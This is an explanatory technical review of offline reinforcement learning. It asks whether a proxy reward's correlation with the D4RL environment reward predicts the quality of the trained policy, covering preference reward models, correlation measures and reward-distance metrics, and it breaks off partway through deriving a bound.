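# Does a proxy reward's correlation with the environment reward predict the quality of offline reinforcement-learning policies?

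## Offline reinforcement learning, proxy rewards and the two ways of checking them

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In offline reinforcement learning, the controller cannot act while it learns, so it learns from a fixed set of recordings that another controller or a person made earlier. Often those recordings have no usable reward, because nobody has managed to write a formula for the desired behaviour. Researchers then compute a substitute, called a proxy reward, usually from people's judgements about which of two recorded behaviours is better.

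Researchers test a proxy reward on benchmarks whose designers wrote a formula for the reward. They withhold this environment reward while they build the proxy and train a policy on it, then use it as the ground truth. They can compare the two rewards value by value, or run the trained policy and add up the environment reward it collects.

The two checks can give conflicting results. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) compared proxy rewards on a set of recordings of hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. One proxy came from the reward model Preference Transformer (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) and another from the paper's own method, SARA. Preference Transformer's reward had a correlation of −0.09 with the environment reward, and SARA's had 0.55. Yet the controller trained on Preference Transformer's reward scored 89.6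 and the one trained on SARA's scored 80.5, on a scale where 0 is a random controller and 100 an expert. The standard deviations are large (28.3 and 48.1), so the nine-point gap may not be real. Even if it isn't, how a reward with a correlation of about zero could train a controller that good still needs explaining.

### States, policies and pessimism

The literature describes an environment as a Markov decision process. At each timestep $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. For hopper the state is a list of 11 numbers: the height and angle of the torso, the joint angles, and the velocities of all these parts. The controller chooses an action $a_t$, here three joint torques. The environment moves to a next state $s_{t+1}$ and gives out a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. One such step, with its state, action, reward and next state, is a transition. The controller's rule for choosing actions is its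 policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the sum of environment rewards that a policy collects when someone runs it is its return. Training algorithms usually aim at the expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Benchmark scores use the plain sum.

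An offline dataset is a fixed collection of transitions, often about a million of them. Learning from one is difficult because it doesn't contain every action a policy might take. Many algorithms estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For an unrecorded action this estimate is a guess, and a policy that picks the action with the highest value tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. An online algorithm can correct such an estimate by trying the action and receiving a poor reward, but an offline algorithm cannot. In the D4RL benchmark, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for online learning, scored −4.3 when trained on recordings of a mediocre running robot, which is worse than taking random actions. Behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores reward, scored 36.1 on the same recordings.

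The usual remedy is pessimism, which means penalising or avoiding actions and states that the dataset covers poorly. Four pessimistic algorithms matter for the experiments on proxy rewards. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains the policy to copy the dataset's actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than average. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions the policy would choose and raises that of recorded actions, so unrecorded actions seldom have the highest estimate. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates how well the better recorded actions do in each state, then gives those actions more weight when copying. It never evaluates unrecorded actions. Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC) trains the policy against a second network, which looks for the value estimate that fits the data but is least favourable to the policy, relative to the behaviour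 that produced the data. Kim and colleagues and Rajaram and colleagues both trained their policies with IQL.

### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from *D4RL*, a suite of tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) built for offline learning. Each task pairs a dataset with a simulator in which researchers can run the trained policy. Without a simulator, they would have to test the policy on a real system or estimate its return from the dataset alone, and Fu and colleagues judged such estimates not yet reliable enough.

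D4RL has seven families of tasks. Gym-MuJoCo holds the locomotion robots hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d. In Maze2D a simple agent has to find its way to a goal, and AntMaze replaces that agent with a four-legged robot that receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Adroit is a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom that hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. FrankaKitchen has a robot arm operate a microwave, a kettle, cabinets and so on. Flow is a set of traffic-control problems, and CARLA is driving from camera images. Studies of proxy rewards draw mainly on Gym-MuJoCo, with some of Adroit, FrankaKitchen and AntMaze. (AntMaze is in doubt. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, reported a serious bug in its implementation and left it out, and Rajaram and colleagues followed them.)

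For each locomotion robot the benchmark offers several grades of data, and the grade says who produced the recordings:

- *random*: a randomly initialised policy;
- *medium*: a policy whose online training Fu and colleagues stopped early;
- *medium-replay*: everything that the medium policy went through in training, up to the point where it reached medium level;
- *medium-expert*: expert recordings and mediocre ones in equal amounts;
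- *expert*: expert trajectories only, as *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the grade.

Each dataset's name combines the robot and the grade. The opening comparison tested the two proxies on hopper-medium-expert, where half of the recordings already show a robot hopping about as well as the benchmark's designers could get it to.

Raw returns are hard to compare across robots, so D4RL rescales them:

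$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert} - \text{return of a random policy}}.$$

*Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two reference returns for halfcheetah as −280.18 and 12,135.0. Behavioural cloning on halfcheetah-medium had a raw return of 4,196.4, which gives $100 \times (4196.4 + 280.18)/(12135.0 + 280.18) \approx 36.1$, the figure quoted above. All grades of one robot share the same reference returns, so scores on hopper-medium-replay and hopper-medium-expert are on the same scale. A policy can score below 0, and it can score above 100 because the "expert" is only a particular reference agent (in Gym-MuJoCo, one that soft actor-critic trained online).

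### From preferences to a trained policy

A study of a proxy reward on D4RL goes through five steps.

Researchers first collect preferences or examples. Kim and colleagues drew random pairs of segments from a dataset, each segment 100 timesteps or about three seconds long. They watched the pairs as video and labelled them themselves, marking which segment better served the task or marking a tie. For hopper, their instructions were to favour moving as far right as possible while using little energy, to mark down a robot that lands unsteadily even if it has travelled further, and to use distance to break near-ties. They labelled 500 pairs for each medium-replay locomotion dataset and 100 for each medium-expert one. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, instead trained several reward models and asked for labels on the pairs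 the models disagreed on most.

From the labels they build the proxy, a function that takes behaviour as input and outputs a number. They then relabel the full dataset by running the function over every transition and replacing the environment reward with its output. Nearly all of those transitions lie outside the labelled segments. A hundred pairs of 100-step segments contain at most 20,000 transitions, and hopper-medium-expert has about two million, so at least 99 per cent of the rewards on that dataset are extrapolated from the labelled segments. Kim and colleagues also rescale the learned rewards at this point to keep training stable, using the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset.

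Next, an offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled dataset. The researchers then run the policy in the simulator and add up the environment reward. For comparison, they usually repeat the training with the environment reward instead of the proxy. This produces the oracle policy, which shows what the same algorithm can do with the same dataset when the reward is right by definition.

### Bradley-Terry reward models

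The most common way to build a proxy from preferences goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each segment has a hidden total merit and that people prefer the segment with more of it, though not without error. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ are two segments, the model gives the probability that a labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ as

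$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)}.$$

Suppose the learned rewards add up to 5 over $\sigma^1$ and to 3 over $\sigma^0$. The probability is then $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. Training adjusts $\hat r$, normally a neural network, to minimise the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels:

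$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the labeller preferred $\sigma^1$, 0 if $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a label that agrees with the model costs about 0.13 and a label that contradicts it costs about 2.13, so contradicted pairs pull hardest on the network.

The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' summed rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as long as the segments have equal length. The loss also doesn't directly constrain how a segment's reward is spread over its steps. A reward of 1 on each of 100 steps and a reward of 100 on the final step alone have the same sum, so they predict the same preferences for that segment. Similar states appear in many segments, so labels on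 different pairs constrain the step rewards indirectly, but with a few hundred labels much of the step-by-step pattern depends on how the network generalises. A Bradley-Terry model can thus predict preferences well and still disagree with the environment reward at individual steps. An and colleagues plotted Preference Transformer's predicted reward against the environment reward on hopper and concluded that the model had failed to capture the underlying structure.

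Preference Transformer is itself a modified Bradley-Terry model. Kim and colleagues objected to two assumptions in the standard version: that the reward at a step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally in a person's judgement. A labeller who watches a robot stumble will remember the stumble. So the model produces two numbers for each step, a reward $\hat r_t$ and an importance weight $w_t$, and puts the weighted sum into the formula:

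$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^0_t \hat r^0_t}.$$

A transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) processes the segment so that $\hat r_t$ depends only on the steps up to and including $t$. Another attention layer uses the whole segment to compute the weights, which add up to 1. If every weight were 1 and the rewards did not depend on history, the formula would reduce to the standard one.

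When relabelling, Kim and colleagues feed the model the most recent 100 transitions and keep only $\hat r_t$, dropping the weights. The model fitted the weighted sum of rewards to people's preferences, but the policy trains on the unweighted rewards. Predicting the weighted sum well does not by itself guarantee sensible unweighted rewards.

### Similarity rewards

A similarity reward uses the same labels but scores behaviour by how closely it resembles behaviour that people liked. Rajaram and colleagues' method makes this comparison in a latent space. A network first turns each stretch of behaviour into a vector of 16 numbers, and the method then measures the similarity between vectors.

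The method first separates the labelled pairs into two sets. Segments that won their comparison go into a preferred set, segments that lost go into a non-preferred set, and tied segments go into both, so the sets don't record which segment beat which. A transformer encoder processes the states and actions of each segment and averages over time to produce one vector per segment. The vectors in each set are then split at random into two subsets, and a second transformer encoder condenses each subset into a single vector. This gives two vectors for preferred behaviour, $z_p^1$ and $z_p^2$, and two for non-preferred behaviour, $z_n^1$ and $z_n^2$.

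Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of like things together and pushes the vectors of unlike things apart. Closeness here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the first preferred vector the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(z_p^1) = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_p^2)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_p^2)/\tau} + e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_n^1)/\tau} + e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_n^2)/\tau}},$$

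with a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1 that sharpens the contrast. The other three vectors have losses of the same form, and the total is their average. The loss is small when the two preferred subsets land close together and far from both non-preferred ones. Rajaram and colleagues reshuffle the subsets in every pass through the data, so the encoders cannot succeed by memorising particular groupings and have to find what preferred segments have in common.

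After training they freeze the encoders and put the entire preferred set through at once, which yields one fixed vector $z_p^*$. To relabel the dataset they encode each trajectory from its start up to step $t$ as $z_t$, and set

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*).$$

The argument for this design is that it should tolerate labelling errors better. In a Bradley-Terry model, a wrongly labelled pair directly pushes the reward in the wrong direction, while in SARA it puts two segments into the wrong sets, where the correctly labelled majority should outweigh them. The drawback is that the reward is less closely tied to any single step. Because $z_t$ summarises the trajectory so far, a bad step at the end of a long good run can still receive a high reward.

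Rajaram and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts similarity to the non-preferred set, $r_t = \alpha \cos(z_t, z_p^*) - \beta \cos(z_t, z_n^*)$. On hopper-medium-replay, the scores stayed between 83.9 and 84.7 for all four settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, including one that ignored the preferred set. The two terms may carry the same information, or the score on this dataset may not depend much on the exact reward. The four scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

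Other similarity rewards rely on optimal transport, a method for matching one collection of points to another with the smallest total distance between matched points. Some imitation-learning methods train a policy to reduce this distance between its trajectories and an expert's. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the matching to spread preference labels from 10 labelled pairs of video clips to thousands of unlabelled pairs, and then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward to the result.

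### Correlation and return

To check correlation, Rajaram and colleagues compute Pearson's coefficient between the proxy reward and the environment reward over every transition in the full dataset. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two rewards follow a straight line. The check needs no policy or simulator. The researchers defend it by saying that the labellers' instructions closely match the environment reward. The match is fairly good for hopper, where the environment reward increases with forward velocity and staying up and decreases with effort, and the instructions use much the same criteria.

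Kim and colleagues, however, compared their human labels with labels computed from the environment reward and found high rates of disagreement on all their tasks. In one example, the environment reward is higher for a robot that is nearer the goal but has flipped over, while the human labeller preferred the one still on its feet. A proxy that follows such human labels will correlate less with the environment reward. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the proxy is bad or that the labellers wanted something slightly different from what the benchmark's designers specified.

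The return check measures what people want from a reward, a good policy, but it is noisy. Rajaram and colleagues run 10 episodes after every fifth epoch of training, average the last eight rounds, average again over eight training runs with different random seeds, and report the highest value this average reaches. Their standard deviations combine the variation between episodes with the variation between training runs, so a reader cannot tell from a figure such as 48.1 how far the average would move if someone repeated the experiment.

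The hopper case is one reason to doubt that the better correlated of two proxies will give the better policy. Another is Shin and colleagues' finding that, on many offline benchmarks, policies trained with a reward of zero everywhere did about as well as those trained with the true reward. Researchers still often treat the two checks as measuring the same thing. An and colleagues, arguing against separate reward models, write that the quality of the learned policy "relies heavily on the quality of the learned rewards". If they are right, and if correlation is a fair measure of reward quality, the better correlated proxy should give the better policy.

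A test of whether a better-correlated proxy gives a better policy must keep the dataset and algorithm the same, because both also strongly affect the return. In the original D4RL results, which used the environment reward throughout, AWR scored 28.4 on hopper-medium-replay and CQL scored 48.6, a difference of about 20 points from the algorithm. CQL scored 98.7 on hopper-medium-expert, so changing the dataset made a difference of about 50 points.

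## Measuring how well a proxy reward correlates with the environment reward

Rajaram and colleagues computed the hopper correlations of −0.09 and 0.55 using Pearson's coefficient over single transitions in the full dataset. For each method, they trained eight proxies from different random seeds and averaged the eight coefficients. Other researchers correlate rewards summed over segments or whole episodes, or use other data, and the same proxy can look good under one procedure and useless under another.

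### Transitions, segments and whole episodes

A correlation over transitions is high only if the proxy is high at the same steps as the environment reward. This test is strict and only partly relevant, because policies differ in the sum of rewards they collect, and the Bradley-Terry loss also depends only on sums.

Summing rewards over a segment can greatly change the correlation. Suppose that the environment reward is constant within each 100-step segment but differs between segments, and that the proxy equals this reward plus independent noise at each step, with a standard deviation five times that of the environment reward. Over single steps the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+25} \approx 0.20$. Summing over 100 steps multiplies the standard deviation of the environment reward by 100 but that of the noise by only 10, so the correlation over segments is $1/\sqrt{1+0.25} \approx 0.89$.

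In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) plotted the estimated reward of 25-step segments against the environment reward on box-close, a simulated robot-arm task, and reported Pearson's coefficient. Rajaram and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their own check, but a coefficient over 25-step sums isn't comparable with one over single steps.

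Comparing total rewards over whole episodes comes closest to comparing returns, but it creates a problem when episodes differ in length. On hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls. A proxy that gives 1 at every step totals 100 over a 100-step episode and 1,000 over a 1,000-step episode. The environment return also tends to grow with episode length, so this proxy would correlate well with it even though it ignores what the robot does at each step. Using segments of equal length avoids this problem.

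### Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and pairwise accuracy

Let $x_i$ be the environment reward of item $i$ (a transition, a segment or an episode) and $y_i$ its proxy reward. Pearson's coefficient is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}.$$

The correlation stays the same if someone multiplies the proxy by a positive number or adds a constant to it. Multiplying also leaves the ranking of policies the same, but adding a constant can change it. For example, if someone subtracts enough from hopper's reward to make every step negative, the new reward has a correlation of 1 with the old one, but the best policy is now to fall over as soon as possible.

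Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks. Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Kendall's coefficient looks at pairs of items instead. If $C$ pairs have the same order under both rewards and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Pairwise preference accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred segment has the higher summed proxy reward. If the labels come from the environment reward, cover every pair and contain no ties, the accuracy equals $(\tau+1)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation between the segments' summed proxy and environment rewards. If the labels come from people, the accuracy measures agreement with their preferences.

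The table applies all four to four segments whose environment rewards sum to 1, 2, 3 and 10.

| Proxy sums | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 (worst two swapped) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 (best two swapped) | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 83% |

Swapping the best two segments would usually harm a policy more than swapping the worst two, because training should steer the policy towards the best behaviour. Only Pearson's coefficient reflects this difference, because it depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, but this also means that a few extreme values can dominate it.

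Rank coefficients have another blind spot when researchers apply them to transitions. Say one policy earns rewards of 2 and 2, and another earns 0 and 3. The first has the higher total. Squaring every reward preserves the order of the steps, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1, but the totals become 8 and 9 and the second policy wins. (Pearson's coefficient is 0.95 here, which would hardly raise an alarm either.)

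Choi and colleagues' results suggest that the gaps between rewards matter. They replaced the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear function, which they describe as equivalent to exponentiating the learned reward. In principle this keeps the order of the segments and widens the gaps among the best ones, so a rank coefficient could miss most of the change. With 500 preference labels and no other change, the success rate rose from 50.2 to 77.3 per cent on a dial-turning task and from 50.5 to 70.2 per cent on a lever-pulling task, but barely changed on box-close.

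### Which recordings to correlate over

The full dataset is a natural choice for measuring the correlation in offline learning, because the algorithm trains on exactly those relabelled rewards. The coefficient then depends on the mixture of recordings as well as on the proxy, so a correlation of 0.5 may mean different things on different datasets. For example, a proxy that gives 1 to every step of an expert recording and 0 to every step of a mediocre one would correlate positively with the environment reward on a medium-expert dataset, because experts receive more reward per step. Yet it contains no information about which of an expert's actions are better. On expert recordings alone, the same proxy would be constant and the coefficient undefined. More generally, where the environment reward hardly varies, small errors in the proxy can push the coefficient close to zero.

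Choi and colleagues instead measured the correlation on the segments they had used to train the reward model. A proxy may fit these segments better than the rest of the data. The coefficients they compare also come from different samples, because the two methods were trained on different segments. With 500 labels, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model used 1,000 segments, two new ones for each label. Choi and colleagues' own method, LiRE, used only about 240, because it compares each new segment with several earlier ones to build a ranked list.

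Both choices leave out behaviour that nobody recorded. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) designed a reward called Mirage to show how much this can matter. In their maze, a point mass has to move round a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the environment reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is larger than at the goal. Their published distances correspond to a correlation between Mirage's episode returns and the true ones of above 0.99 on episodes from a random policy and practically 1 on episodes from an expert. Neither policy went near the spot often enough to lower the correlation much. A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, while one trained on the environment reward had −5.2.

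Fresh rollouts of the trained policy would have revealed the fault, because they would contain the states where the two rewards disagree. But collecting them requires a simulator and a trained policy, and a researcher who has both can measure the return directly. Gleave and colleagues also trained their policies online. An offline policy that stays close to its data would be drawn to the mirage only if the dataset included it, so the case for using the full dataset is stronger for offline learning than their experiment suggests.

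Averaging over seeds can also hide large differences between proxies. When Rajaram and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the labels on hopper-medium-expert, SARA's correlation averaged 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.55. With a spread that wide, some of the eight proxies probably had a strong positive correlation with the environment reward and others a negative one, so the average describes few of them.

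### Is the environment reward the right standard?

Rajaram and colleagues use the correlation to estimate how faithful a proxy reward is to the labellers' judgements, which relies on the labellers' instructions matching the environment reward. They match less closely for walker2d, a two-legged robot, than for hopper. Walker2d's environment reward consists of forward velocity, a bonus for staying up and a penalty for effort. Kim and colleagues also told their labellers to mark down a robot that slips or walks on only one leg, but the environment reward doesn't directly penalise either behaviour.

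Kim and colleagues measured how often people disagreed with a scripted teacher, a program that always prefers the segment with the larger sum of environment reward. They found frequent disagreement, and they also trained policies on both kinds of label. On hopper-medium-replay, a plain Bradley-Terry model led to a score of 62.8 with scripted labels and 11.6 with human ones. On hopper-medium-expert, however, Preference Transformer led to 39.1 with scripted labels and 69.0 with human ones. The standard deviations there are about 30 points, so the advantage of human labels may not be real. Still, labels computed from the benchmark's own reward don't reliably produce better scores on that reward. An and colleagues also saw a large drop with scripted labels when they trained with CQL on Preference Transformer's reward, and they concluded that the two kinds of label "should not be treated interchangeably".

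Human labels matched the environment reward better in a larger comparison. For *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 50 people label each pair of behaviours while a simulated walker learned online to stand, walk and run. The majority label usually agreed with the environment reward, though less so for standing than for walking. After the first round of feedback, when behaviour was still mostly random, human labels gave better policies than computed labels. For walking, they reached 0.87 of the return of a policy trained on the environment reward, against 0.69 for computed labels. In the last part of training, computed labels gave the better policies, reaching 0.96 for standing against 0.61 for human labels. Metcalf and colleagues infer that people give worse guidance as behaviour gets close to the target.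 If that carries over to D4RL, human labels will be least reliable for pairs of expert segments, which are common in medium-expert data.

Researchers interpret conflicts between human labels and the environment reward differently. Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that human labels and true rewards "frequently do not align". In Kim and colleagues' labels for hopper-medium-replay, they found segments that people had preferred despite a low environment reward. SARA's encoder placed these far from the other preferred segments, which Rajaram and colleagues count as robustness to poor labels. Kim and colleagues discuss such conflicts on other tasks, where they consider the human judgement correct and the environment reward short-sighted. Some conflicts are surely labelling mistakes and others are faults in the reward, but a correlation coefficient can't distinguish between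 them.

Accuracy on held-out labelled pairs would measure the proxy's faithfulness to the labellers more directly. It would also show how much correlation to expect. If the labels agree with the environment reward on 75 per cent of pairs, a proxy that reproduces every label has an accuracy of 75 per cent against the environment reward, or a Kendall coefficient of 0.5 if there are no ties. A higher value would mean that the proxy disagreed with some of the labels.

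The environment reward is the wrong standard when the policy is meant to learn a different task. Kim and colleagues used 300 human preference labels to teach the hopper double backflips, and there is no reason to expect a good backflip reward to correlate with a reward for hopping forwards. But anyone predicting a D4RL score has to use the environment reward, because D4RL computes the score from it.

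### Low correlations that do no harm

Even where the environment reward is the right standard, a proxy can have a negative correlation with it and still rank every policy correctly. The best-known case is potential-based shaping. Someone assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward of each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

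As an example, an episode has three steps and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The true rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the four successive states have potentials 0, 4, 2 and 0.

| Step | Environment reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 − 4 = −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation between the two reward columns is about −0.36. But the changes in potential cancel over any episode that starts and ends at potential 0, so each policy's return is unchanged, and so is the ranking of policies. Rank correlations across transitions also fail to reflect this agreement, since Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 0 here.

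Segments only partly solve the problem. Over the first two steps, the environment reward sums to 0 and the shaped reward to 2, because the segment ends at a higher potential than it started from. Whole episodes have the same problem if they start in different states. Gleave and colleagues show that when starting states are random, a suitable choice of potentials can bring the correlation between returns arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

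Shaping can thus lower the correlation without changing which policy is best. Preference Transformer's reward on hopper has a correlation of −0.09 with the environment reward. The learned reward could be a shaped version of the environment reward, or it could be mostly noise.

Sparse rewards lower the coefficient in a similar way. If the environment gives a reward of 1 on the last step of a 100-step episode and 0 before, a proxy that rises steadily from 1 to 100 as the robot approaches its goal has a correlation of only 0.17 with the environment reward, even though it would be a helpful training signal. FrankaKitchen's reward depends on completing subtasks, so it also carries little information about progress toward them. SARA's average correlation was 0.06 on the kitchen-mixed dataset and 0.84 on walker2d-medium-expert, and some of that gap may come from the kind of environment reward rather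 than from a worse proxy.

The correlation can also fall when a proxy depends on earlier steps, as Preference Transformer's and SARA's rewards do, while the environment reward depends on the current step, as the locomotion rewards do. Suppose a robot earns 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 as it stumbles and recovers, and the proxy is the running average of those rewards. The proxy's only error is delay, yet the correlation is 0.57. Unlike shaping, a delay is not guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies, so a middling correlation for such a proxy may or may not indicate a problem.

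### Distances that ignore shaping

Gleave and colleagues designed a measure that removes shaping before it compares two rewards. They call it the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its first stage, canonicalisation, replaces each reward by

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m,$$

where $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$ when random draws decide both the action and the next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. Researchers choose the distributions for these draws. If a high potential at $s'$ has inflated the reward for arriving there, it lowers the reward for leaving by the same amount, and the two effects cancel.

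At the first step of the three-step episode, for example, shaping added 4 to the reward. If the random draws are uniform over the four states, the mean potential is 1.5. The average shaping term is then 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 for a move from the second state, which has potential 4, to a random state. It is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 for a move from the first state to a random state, and 0 for a move between two random states. The canonical form adds the first of these averages to the reward and subtracts the other two, so the total from shaping is 4 − 2.5 − 1.5 − 0 = 0. Shaping also cancels at the other steps, so both rewards have the same canonical form.

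The second stage computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have an EPIC distance of 0.

Gleave and colleagues tested this first on a point mass that moves along a line. For a sparse reward and its shaped equivalent, EPIC came out below 0.001, while the distance based on episode returns was 0.56 because the starting position was random. In the maze they compared four learned rewards with the environment reward, using episodes from a random policy:

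| Training method for the reward | EPIC distance | Return of the policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial imitation, reward from states only | 0.572 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial imitation, reward from states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 |

The order of the four rewards stayed the same when they computed EPIC on expert episodes or on a mixture. Mirage's EPIC distance was also misleadingly small on random and expert episodes, at 0.017 and 0.00005, but it rose to 0.397 on the mixture. The maze results give some support to the idea that a good measure of reward similarity predicts returns. However, they come from online training in a small environment, and the four rewards fall into two obvious groups, so they provide little evidence about proxies of similar quality. Gleave and colleagues also prove an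 upper limit on the return a policy can lose at a given EPIC distance, provided that the chosen transitions cover what the policies do.

EPIC is harder to apply to proxies in offline learning because its canonicalisation randomly pairs states that may never follow one another, such as a robot lying on the floor in one step and in mid-hop in the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. The paper proposes DARD, which also uses the Pearson distance between canonical rewards but canonicalises with transitions that are plausible under the environment's dynamics. This requires a model of the dynamics or suitable data.

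EPIC is also hard to apply to history-dependent proxies, because its formula is defined for rewards that depend on a single transition. To canonicalise Preference Transformer's or SARA's reward, a researcher would have to invent a history for every random transition, and the result would depend on the histories chosen.

*STARC* (2023) puts these measures into a common form. EPIC turns out to be half the distance between two canonical rewards after dividing each by its size:

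$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{C(R_1)}{\lVert C(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{C(R_2)}{\lVert C(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for a weighted root-mean-square size. The STARC family keeps this recipe and varies the canonical form, the measure of size and the distance. Its members bound the worst-case loss of return from below as well as from above, so a large STARC distance also carries information. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that EPIC has no lower bound: in an environment where actions make no difference, every policy has the same return however far apart the rewards are.

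The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares a proxy reward with a person's ranking of trajectories instead of with the environment reward. Researchers rank the same trajectories by their summed proxy reward and compute a Kendall-style rank correlation between the two rankings. This requires no invented transitions, so it works for proxies that depend on history, and shaping cancels as long as the trajectories share a starting state and run to the end of the episode. Because the coefficient measures agreement with the person's ranking, a proxy could have a perfect coefficient and still lead to a lower D4RL score, for example where people penalise a one-legged walk that walker2d's reward permits.

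## What a given correlation guarantees about the trained policy

Researchers measure a proxy's correlation on recorded transitions, but a policy's return depends on the transitions the policy produces. A high correlation limits how badly the policy can do if the two sets of transitions are alike, but it guarantees nothing if they differ enough. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves an inequality that shows how fast the guarantee weakens as the policy's transitions become less like the recorded ones.

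### Deriving the bound

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of dataset transitions with state $s$ and action $a$, and let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the corresponding share when policy $\pi$ runs, with later steps discounted. The policy's average environment reward per step is then the mean of that reward under $\mu_\pi$.

The first step is to standardise both rewards over the dataset, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Call the results $Z$ for the environment reward and $\tilde Z$ for the proxy. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 on the data, and their correlation is $\rho$. The proxy then splits into two parts,

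$$\tilde Z = \rho Z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; W,$$

where the remainder $W$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 on the data, and has no correlation with $Z$ there. Averaging over the policy's transitions and rearranging gives, for positive $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[W]}{\rho}.$$

The left-hand side is the true gain: how far the policy's average environment reward lies above the dataset's, in standard deviations. The first term on the right is the proxy gain, the same quantity for the proxy. The only unknown on the right is the policy's average of $W$. Since $W$ averages 0 on the data, any other average under the policy comes from the difference between the two distributions, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits it:

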